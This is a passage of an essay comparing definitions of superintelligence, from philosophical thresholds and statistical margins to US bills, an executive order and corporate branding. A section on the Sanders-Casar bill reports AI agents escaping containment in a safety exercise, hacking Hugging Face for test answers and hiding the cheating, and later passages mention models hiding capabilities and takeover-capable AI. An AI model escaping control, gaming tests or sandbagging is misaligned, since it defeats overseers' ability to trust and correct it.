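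The mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human would fall there. If it never rested, it would do about 4,900 ordinary working years of work in one calendar year. That is close to the 6,000 of the loose reading but only a twentieth of the lowest figure in the table, which about twenty-one copies of it would reach. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests a similar mixture of speed and numbers as a "bare baseline" for superintelligence, with many AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed. A thousand of them would do 100,000 person-years of work in a year.

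Person-years are only a rough guide, because extra people help with some tasks and not with others. Genewein and colleagues allow for this by setting the standard at the best result people could achieve, whether through one outstanding individual or a team of the ideal size, drawn from the whole human population. The standard for designing an airliner is therefore what an entire company could achieve, while the standard for a novel is what one novelist could write in ten years.

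The speed requirement is harder to defend. As with the sped-up copy of a human mind, waiting limits the gain from faster thinking, and a tenfold speed-up is impossible if waiting takes up more than 10 per cent of the ten years. A trial that follows patients for five years takes at least five years, however clever the person running it. The paper lists the pace of real-world experiments among the limits on any ASI. To be consistent, it would have to apply the tenfold requirement only to thinking time, or count much of medicine and biology among the exceptions that "virtually all" allows.

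Nobody can run the comparison, either. AI may already have passed the bar on single problems. Genewein and colleagues' examples include AI-produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. Computer scientists had failed to settle it in more than twenty years, but they were also working on other things. We can only guess what tens of thousands of experts would have found if they had worked on nothing else for a decade.

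### Why 2010?

The 2010 date keeps the human standard fixed. Bostrom tied his baseline to the early twenty-first century for much the same reason. People become more capable as they get better tools and textbooks, and in the extreme case they could match an ASI on any task by building one and asking it for the answer. A standard that included this option would be impossible to beat. Genewein and colleagues think that one group of experts starting with 2010 technology could not build an ASI in ten years. The world's AI researchers did not build one between 2010 and 2020, which supports this view.

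They also consider a stricter rule, which they call "human obsolescence". Under this rule, a system would be superintelligent if it performed virtually as well alone as it did with a large group of people. Chess shows how this differs from being better than people. A computer beat the world champion in a match in 1997, but for some years afterwards chess programs did not meet the stricter rule, because a strong player working with a program could still beat the program alone.

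This rule has the advantage of not requiring a date or a unit of intelligence, but it still contains the word "virtually". It could also set the threshold much higher, because people may be able to add something useful to a system far more capable than any group of them. The paper rejects it partly because its name is misleading. Even if people could no longer improve an ASI's thinking, they would still have to decide which results they found worthwhile.

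At the other end, they say that a system at expert level in every field but above it in none would arguably be superintelligent too. It would lie between their AGI and their ASI. Whether such a system has a lead depends on whether we compare it with people one at a time or with the best person in each field. Suppose there are a hundred fields and each expert has mastered one of them. The system ties with the physicist at physics and beats her in the other ninety-nine fields, and the same is true for every other expert. It therefore outperforms each person in 99 per cent of fields without outperforming the best person in any.

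### Percentiles

It is easier to compare a candidate with individuals than with groups, because we can test individuals but have to guess what groups could do. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rank AI systems by the share of people they outperform. They define four levels above "emerging", which is roughly the level of an unskilled person. The table shows what these four levels would mean in an occupation with 10 million skilled workers whose ability follows a bell curve.

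| Level | People the system must match or beat | Standard deviations above the skilled average | Workers still at or above this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 50% of skilled adults | 0 | 5 million |
| Expert | 90% of skilled adults | 1.3 | 1 million |
| Virtuoso | 99% of skilled adults | 2.3 | 100,000 |
| Superhuman | 100% of humans | about 5.2 | none |

Each level has a narrow version and a general one. The chess program Stockfish is superhuman but narrow, while a system that was superhuman and general would be an artificial superintelligence.

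The top level requires no particular margin over the best human, although the step up to it is the largest in the table. A system that is one per cent better than the best human outperforms 100 per cent of humans, and so does one that is a thousand times better, because nobody can rank higher than first. If one person were already the world's best at everything, Bostrom's drug would be enough to put her above the whole human record. The levels leave out the word "greatly", so they don't specify how large a margin it requires.

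Morris and colleagues classify breadth only as "narrow" or "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an objection by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who think that generality comes in degrees and propose five levels of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further, and that there is no agreed procedure for revising the levels or the tests behind them.

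In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), three of whom helped develop the levels, propose a way to make such comparisons in practice. They divide thinking into ten faculties, such as memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. The system and a large sample of people do the same tasks under the same conditions, and the system's result for each faculty is the percentage of people it outperforms. The best result they describe is the 99th percentile in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 10<sup>20</sup> would achieve that. They are related, so the true proportion is much higher, but it must still be below one in a hundred.

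Burnell and colleagues do not say where superintelligence begins, and their method would not be well suited to locating it. They compare the system with adults who have finished secondary school, whereas the levels use skilled adults. A good law student knows more law than 99 per cent of adults but less than most lawyers. Burnell and colleagues also considered requiring the system to match the best person in the sample, but pointed out that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to estimate. The maximum also depends on how many people take the test, so a developer could make a system look superhuman by testing fewer people. On a bell curve, the best of 100 people will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of everyone alive about 6.3.

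*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) gives an even weaker definition. It counts a general-purpose AI as "superhuman" if the AI outperforms a representative rational human player in at least one game, that player never outperforms it in any game, and human experts never judge its play to be below average. An average person who took Bostrom's drug would meet all three conditions, as would anyone slightly above average at everything. The definition suits its purpose of proving a theorem about games, but it makes hundreds of millions of people superhuman if abilities at different games are correlated strongly enough.

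### Human differences as the unit

Another way to make "greatly" exact is to require a lead at least as large as some familiar difference in intelligence. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers distinguishes two levels above human intelligence. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, by any amount. "AI++", which he equates with superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In a later reply to critics, he describes superintelligence more loosely as "intelligence of far greater than human levels".

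The comparison with a mouse conveys a large distance, but we need a scale to measure it. Suppose we use the number of neurons, which is about 71 million in a mouse and 86 billion in a person. If "as far beyond" means adding the same difference again, an AI++ needs about 172 billion neurons, twice as many as a person. If it means multiplying by the same ratio, an AI++ needs about 1,200 times as many as a person. Neurons are a poor measure of intelligence, since an African elephant has about three times as many as a person, but with any other scale we would still have to choose between the difference and the ratio.

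The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a smaller unit, the gap between the best human and the median professional. It calls a system superintelligent if the system leads the best human by twice that gap at virtually all cognitive tasks. One advantage of this unit is that researchers could measure it in each field. The threshold also adjusts to each task, since a smaller lead is enough where professionals hardly differ.

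This threshold, too, depends on whether we add or multiply. Suppose the best programmer produces ten times as much working code as the median one. Her lead is nine times the median's output, so adding twice that lead to her own output gives 28 times the median. If we count in ratios, she is one tenfold step ahead, and two more such steps give 1,000 times the median. The threshold also depends on the size of the profession. The best of ten professionals will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. For the same work, a superintelligence would therefore need to lead the best professional by about 3 standard deviations in the smaller profession but more than 6 in the larger one.

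### Better than everyone, or perfect

Each of these rules has a problem with tasks that people already do perfectly, because no system can do them better. Yudkowsky's rule, in Arbital's *Superintelligent*, accounts for such tasks by grading performance in a domain as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman or optimal. A weakly superhuman player beats all humans most of the time, and most humans all of the time. A strongly superhuman one is better than every human "by a significant margin". A superintelligence has to be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain, so it can still qualify if people draw against it at tic-tac-toe, as long as it plays optimally.

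Requiring this in every domain is stricter than Bostrom's "virtually all", but "significant" is no more exact than his "greatly". Yudkowsky adds a test that needs no unit of measurement. We should almost never be able to find a mistake that a superintelligence is predictably making. It might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms there are in the Sun, but we should not be able to say that its estimate is probably 10 per cent too low because hydrogen atoms are light, since it would already have corrected for that. Similarly, if we can see a better way for it to achieve its goals, we should doubt either that it is superintelligent or that we have understood those goals.

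The test is very demanding because it compares a mind with human groups as well as individuals. Even the world's best human forecaster could fail it, because a group of specialists would sometimes know something relevant that she did not. The test is also a better measure of whether a mind has weaknesses than of how large its lead is. A mind that avoided every error people could predict might be only slightly better than they are on some subjects.

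### When a tiny lead is statistically significant

In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) gives what looks like a precise margin. His scale takes its name from the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by how much energy they use. It runs from fixed automation at level 0 to full AGI at level 4, with superintelligence as level 5. To reach level 5, an AI agent must beat teams of human experts in every family of tasks by a standardised margin, for which he suggests a cut-off of 2. The margin is

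*m* = (*q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>H</sub>) / (*s*/√*n*)

where *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>H</sub> are the average quality of the agent's work and the experts' work, each from 0 to 1. The number of tasks in the family is *n*, and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between agent and experts from one task to the next.

Suppose the agent averages 0.81 and the experts 0.80 on 400 tasks, and the difference between them has a standard deviation *s* of 0.1. Then *s*/√*n* is 0.1/20, or 0.005. The agent's lead of 0.01 is twice that, so it passes.

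| Tasks in the family | Lead in quality | Standardised margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.2 | fails |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | fails |
| 400 | 0.01 | 2 | passes |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 10 | passes easily |

The agent is equally good in every row, and only the length of the test changes. The denominator measures our uncertainty about the average lead, and this uncertainty shrinks as the number of tasks grows. A margin of 2 is therefore good evidence that the agent is better than the experts, but not that it is much better. To pass with a lead of *d*, the agent needs (2*s*/*d*)<sup>2</sup> tasks, so even a lead of 0.001 is enough with 40,000 tasks.

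Bostrom's drug could pass in the same way. If a team of experts averages 0.80 and the drug improves the quality of its work by one per cent, its average will rise to 0.808. With the same spread of 0.1, a test of 625 tasks would give the team a standardised margin of 2 over an identical team that had not taken the drug.

A tiny lead would not be enough to reach level 5, because Chojecki sets five other conditions. For example, the agent must keep improving itself without slowing much, regularly find and adopt new tools, and produce good work cheaply. Its overall index must also be two fixed steps above the level of full AGI. In one of his illustrations, each step divides the remaining distance to a perfect score by about 2.7, so an agent that reached AGI at 0.90 would need about 0.986. This condition measures progress since AGI, not the lead over human experts, which only has to be statistically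 significant.

The formula also fails where performance has a ceiling. If the agent and the experts all play tic-tac-toe perfectly, the lead and the spread are both zero, so the margin is zero divided by zero. Chojecki would need something like Yudkowsky's allowance for optimal play.

Fixing the main problem is easy. We could subtract two standard errors from the measured lead and require what remains to exceed a stated minimum:

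*d* − 2*s*/√*n* ≥ minimum lead

With a minimum of 0.1 and the same spread, a lead of 0.01 fails however many tasks the test has, while a lead of 0.15 passes once there are 16. Adding tasks makes the verdict more reliable without letting leads below the minimum pass. Someone still has to choose the minimum, because no statistical test can set it.

### One enhanced woman

Suppose a woman scores three standard deviations above the best living person on every mental test, including tests of knowledge, tact and judgement as well as puzzles. If the best living person on each test is 6.3 standard deviations above average, she is 9.3 above it. That would correspond to an IQ of about 240, although IQ scores aren't meaningful that high. These thresholds were mostly written for machines, but we can apply their comparisons to her.

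| Rule | Compared with | Lead required | Does she qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues, main bar | tens of thousands of experts | any, in a tenth of the time | No |
| Genewein and colleagues, human obsolescence | herself plus a large group | the group adds virtually nothing | No |
| Genewein and colleagues, lesser form | the experts in each field | none | Yes |
| Morris and colleagues, top level | every human | any | Yes |
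| Chalmers, AI+ | the most intelligent human | any | Yes |
| Chalmers, AI++ | the most intelligent human | that human's lead over a mouse | Almost certainly not |
| AI Futures Project | the best human at each task | twice the best human's lead over the median professional | No, in most fields |
| Arbital, grades of performance | every human | "significant" | Probably |
| Arbital, no predictable mistakes | every human and human group | none | No |
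| Chojecki, margin only | teams of experts | two standard errors | Not where teams can divide up the work |

The Legg-Hutter score is missing because it comes with no cut-off and nobody could calculate hers.

Most of the disagreement comes from whether the baseline is individuals or groups. She is ahead of every individual at everything, and three standard deviations is the gap between an average person and someone with an IQ of 145. But she often loses to groups. She could probably find a better idea for an aircraft wing than any engineering team, but she could not draw up and check the millions of parts in an airliner by herself. On a task like that, she would miss even the tiny margin that Chojecki requires.

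The rules that compare her with individuals differ in how large a lead they require. If the median professional in a field is one standard deviation above the general average, the best living person is 5.3 standard deviations above that professional. The AI Futures Project's rule then requires her to be another 10.6 above the best person, and she is 3 above. Her lead would be enough only where the best person is no more than 1.5 standard deviations above the median professional, as in the profession with ten members.

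Making her cleverer would eventually satisfy that rule, but it would not meet the main threshold set by Genewein and colleagues, because one person can do only so much work in a day. Ten thousand women like her could divide up the work and would probably outperform ten thousand of today's experts at nearly everything, but to meet the threshold they would also have to finish ten years' work in one.

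## How laws, campaigns and companies use the word

If somebody faces prison for building a superintelligence, the court must decide borderline cases that a philosopher could leave open. Since 2025, campaigners, members of Congress and the US President have used the word in public documents. Most of them set a far lower threshold than Bostrom did.

### A petition and two bills

In October 2025 more than 800 AI experts and public figures signed a call to halt the development of superintelligence, as reported in The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition on its development until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The demand does not define superintelligence, but a paragraph of context describes it as AI that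 "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

This definition is close to Bostrom's, with "significantly" instead of "greatly". But "all humans" could mean each human separately or all of them together. Although the signatories were worried about AI, the enhanced woman who scores three standard deviations above the best living person on every test would probably qualify on the first reading. She wouldn't qualify on the second, because large groups can do things that she can't. A company of ordinary people wouldn't qualify on either reading, because it can't write better novels than the best novelist.

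A few weeks earlier, the senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has three characteristics, or that somebody could easily modify to have them:

1. It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
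2. It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
3. It might be able to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control, which would pose "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

The second characteristic requires a system only to match people, not exceed them, and only in "most" domains or tasks. Counting domains can give a different result from counting tasks. If a list has 100 tasks in ten domains, and 60 of the tasks belong to three of the domains, a system that can do only those 60 matches people on most tasks but in only three domains. The bill doesn't say which humans are the standard.

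Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions, and an AI system that meets either would be illegal. The first covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

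Other accounts of the bill describe a higher threshold. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it applies to a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, and Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes Sanders's office as saying "surpass". Unlike "match or exceed", those wordings would allow a system exactly as capable as a person.

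| Definition | Margin | Breadth | Baseline | Could a person or a human group qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | "significantly outperform" | "essentially all cognitive tasks" | "all humans" | An enhanced person might fit the wording, but the campaign is about AI |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | none ("match or exceed") | "most domains or tasks" | human performance, not specified further | No, AI only |
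| Sanders-Casar bill, first definition | none ("match or exceed") | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | human performance, not specified further | No, AI only |
| Sanders-Casar bill, second definition | enough to disempower humanity | not stated | humanity, or the US government | No, AI only |

Both bills exclude people only because their definitions are limited to AI. If the first Sanders-Casar definition also covered people, an ordinary adult would be a superintelligence, even without taking Bostrom's one per cent drug, because she matches ordinary human performance across a broad range of tasks.

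A low bar makes more sense as a precaution than as a definition. Someone who wants to prevent superintelligence may want the law to apply well before a machine reaches it. Sanders told the Senate he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). But the bill could have kept the usual meaning of "superintelligence" and set a separate, lower limit on what companies may build.

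Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the Casar-Sanders bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Some existing systems may already qualify, since deceiving people takes much less than superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating.

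### Counting computing power instead

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines superintelligence only for research and advice, and would not make building one illegal. The Department of Energy would test advanced AI systems, assess whether they might reach superintelligence, and suggest what the government should do if one seemed likely, including taking control of its development. A company would have to take part in the testing if it trained a system with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (single steps of arithmetic), and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day if it refused.

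Ten thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would take about 116 days to reach the threshold. Engineers can also estimate the total before they start, using a standard rule of thumb for language models:

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of data would need about 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is just over the line.

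The main advantage of such a threshold is that a company knows its duties in advance, without having to guess how a court will interpret "most domains". Inspectors can also check the figure against records of chips and electricity. A model cannot lower the figure by performing badly on purpose, which matters because the bill lists hiding true capabilities as a kind of "scheming behavior".

But computing power measures what goes into a system, and systems with the same input can differ greatly in ability. A person's intelligence doesn't change in any special way when her brain reaches 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If each instruction counts as one operation, that takes about 32 years on the highest estimate of the brain's processing power in Bostrom's 2003 FAQ, and about 32,000 years on the lowest.

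The threshold also doesn't depend on how broad a system's abilities are. A company that used 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a system that only made videos would have the same duties as one that used as many to train a general-purpose assistant. Only training counts toward the threshold, so it doesn't capture two of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, speed and collective superintelligence. Running a finished model a thousand times faster, or having a million copies work together, adds nothing to the total.

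A fixed number also goes out of date. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, performance that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations when the bill became law would take an eighth as many two years later, and less than a thousandth as many when the testing programme expired after seven years. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by law.

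Lawmakers can reduce these problems by treating the number as a first guess. The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has unusually powerful capabilities. The developer can try to show that its model does not pose the risks the law targets, and officials can add models that fall below that number. This covers more of the right systems, but officials again have to make some of the judgements that the number was meant to replace.

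Data centres are a cruder proxy. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the call for a prohibition on superintelligence, but it would stop the construction of new AI data centres. Sanders introduced the bill in March as the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Inspectors can easily see a data centre under construction. However, the same building could run a hospital's diagnostic software or be used to develop superintelligence, and a company can train better models in the data centres it already has.

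### Is the word too vague to enforce?

The Sanders-Casar bill attaches penalties to the word "superintelligence", which makes its vagueness a legal problem as well as a philosophical one. A person who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the state dissolves it.

American courts can strike down a criminal law if people cannot tell what it forbids. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court considered an Oklahoma law that made contractors pay the "current rate" of wages in their area. Employers in any area paid many different rates, so a contractor could not know which one would satisfy the law. The Court objected that "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning".

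An AI developer could make the same complaint about "a broad range of domains". Claude Fable 5.2, for example, matched professionals on about two-fifths of the varied freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A prosecutor could call that a broad range, and the defence could reply that the model failed most of the projects.

The usual reply is that laws often use vague words. Drivers must take reasonable care, for example, and juries decide what was reasonable without a numerical standard. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), businessmen argued that the criminal part of antitrust law was too vague because it banned only "undue" restraints of trade. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected the argument, writing that the law is "full of instances where a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree.

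This shows that vagueness alone does not make a law unenforceable. But courts can interpret "reasonable" using centuries of decisions about careful and careless behaviour, and jurors know from experience how people drive. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligences. Courts can also take a long time to settle what a new legal phrase means, and LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025) predicts that they will need some years to clarify even "generally applicable", a much more ordinary phrase than "superintelligence".

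Courts also tend to decide what "reasonable" means after something has gone wrong. That is acceptable for car crashes, because later drivers can learn from the verdict. It would be a poor way to enforce a ban whose supporters fear that the first violation could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

The phrase about systems that somebody could "easily" modify creates a further difficulty. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that lengthened sentences for people whose earlier crimes carried "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate how dangerous it was. The Court said it did not object in general to applying a standard like "substantial risk" to what somebody had actually done. By analogy, a court could compare an existing system's test results with those of people, but it would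 have a weaker basis for its ruling if it had to imagine a modified system that nobody had built.

Sanders and Casar's best answer is probably the new federal agency their bill would create. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before release. The vague phrase "a broad range" would remain in the law, but the agency could turn it into a list of tests, and developers who were unsure could ask before spending any money, so fewer people would have to guess what it means.

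Businesses have used a similar solution for the term "AGI", agreeing on who decides whether it applies without making it more precise. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. This definition is also vague, and a lot of money depended on it because some of Microsoft's rights under its agreement with OpenAI would change once AGI arrived. In October 2025, the two companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had built AGI.

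### Superintelligence as a brand

Companies that use the word in advertising have no reason to define it exactly. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, announced that his company would bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. He described an assistant that would know its users well and help them pursue their goals, create things and be better friends. The word "personal" indicates whom the assistant is for, but Zuckerberg did not say how much better than a person it would have to be at any of this to count as superintelligent.

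Meta also uses the word for something far more extreme. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, recently warned of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Unlike "a thousand times faster", "1000x smarter" has no clear meaning, but such a system would have to be enormously more capable than a helpful assistant on a phone.

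The computer scientist David Bader, quoted in *‘It’s missing something’* (2025), said that companies' rush to claim the word had more to do with "competitive positioning" than with technical breakthroughs. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* reports that Zuckerberg and Elon Musk replaced "AI" with "superintelligence" when they presented their companies' results in the autumn of 2026.

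On 22 September 2026, Donald Trump announced that official documents would call AI "super intelligence", as Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. He told the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". A week later he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence".

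Giella explains that the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already counts as artificial intelligence, which is any machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people have set. The order does not claim that machines have passed any threshold, and its definition does not require a system to outperform anyone, by any amount or across any range of tasks. The definition includes spam filters and the chess program Deep Fritz, which Bostrom considered too narrow to be superintelligent. It excludes people, however intelligent, because they are not machines.

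The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), but it gave the President's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Agencies have followed the order unevenly. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" in science, but six of the twelve projects listed had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told his state's agencies to keep using the old term.

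Critics object to the new name for different reasons. Sammons (2026), in *No, It's Not "Super Intelligence"*, thinks that AI only simulates intelligence, so "artificial" is accurate and "super" wrongly suggests a real intelligence superior to ours. Representative Ted Lieu accepts that the word could apply to a machine, but wants Congress to save it for a model that has reached or is close to "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu's reason is more relevant here, because a simulated intelligence that greatly outperformed us would still meet Bostrom's definition.

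If the government's usage spread, people would find it harder to say what they were for or against. Someone who read the 2025 petition with the federal definition in mind would think its signatories wanted to ban spam filters. The Sanders-Casar bill avoids this confusion by defining its terms, but people don't do that in most conversations.

### "Overwhelming superintelligence"

People who worry about AI risk have argued online about what to do as people use "superintelligence" more loosely. One writer proposed a new term, "overwhelming superintelligence", for a mind overwhelmingly smarter than all of humanity. The writer expected people to keep using "superintelligence" for systems that are very good at some kinds of coding but lose focus on long tasks. Preserving the meaning of a short, attractive word seemed hopeless to the writer, but a clumsy phrase that nobody wants to use in casual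 conversation might keep its meaning for longer.

Others defended the original sense. One participant quoted Bostrom's definition and asked whether, on the looser use, the chess computer Deep Blue or even a pocket calculator would be a superintelligence. Another thought the word naturally suggests a much larger gap, since Superman isn't just slightly stronger than the strongest human. A third was willing to coin new terms that marked useful distinctions, but didn't want careful writers to give up a good word whenever somebody misused it on social media.

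Defenders of the original meaning are right that Bostrom's definition has always required a large lead. But it has never required a single mind to outthink all of humanity, which is closer to what he called "strong superintelligence" in 2014. The enhanced woman might well be a superintelligence in his sense, though nobody would call her overwhelming. A separate name for the higher level would therefore be useful even if everyone used "superintelligence" as he defined it.

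A different objection is that "overwhelming" does not describe a level of intelligence, because whether a machine could overwhelm us depends partly on how well we have prepared. The same machine might defeat a society with poor computer security and fail against one that used other AI systems to guard its networks. The writer who proposed the term thought this was an advantage, because it shows that people can stay safe either by not building such a machine or by making society harder to overwhelm.

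One participant suggested calling such systems "takeover-capable". Some individuals have taken over large parts of the world despite being cleverer than their neighbours in only a few ways, so a machine might not need to be far better than us at everything. Another participant preferred "independence gaining", for an AI that could get the energy and hardware it needed without further human help. How intelligent it would have to be depends on its surroundings. An AI with internet access might earn money and order parts by post, while one limited to the technology of the 1800s might have to mine coal and build a steam engine to drive a mechanical computer.

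The second Sanders-Casar definition is of this type, and it avoids many of the difficulties that the word "superintelligence" causes. Applying it doesn't require weighing mathematics against tact or deciding how many domains are "virtually all". It also makes clear why the threshold matters, which a lead of three standard deviations does not. But its wording is vague elsewhere, since "undermining" a government could mean anything from a coup to a well-organised campaign of false rumours.

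It is also hard to test. Regulators can calculate how many operations a model's training will use before it begins, but they can't let a model try to take over the world to see whether it would succeed. They would have to predict the result from smaller experiments, in which a capable model might hide its abilities.

A definition by consequence also measures something other than intelligence. A few dozen army officers with ordinary IQs can overthrow a government if they have tanks and the element of surprise. The enhanced woman, working alone with a laptop, probably couldn't, although she is far more intelligent than any of them. If "takeover-capable" applied to people, it would cover the officers but not her.
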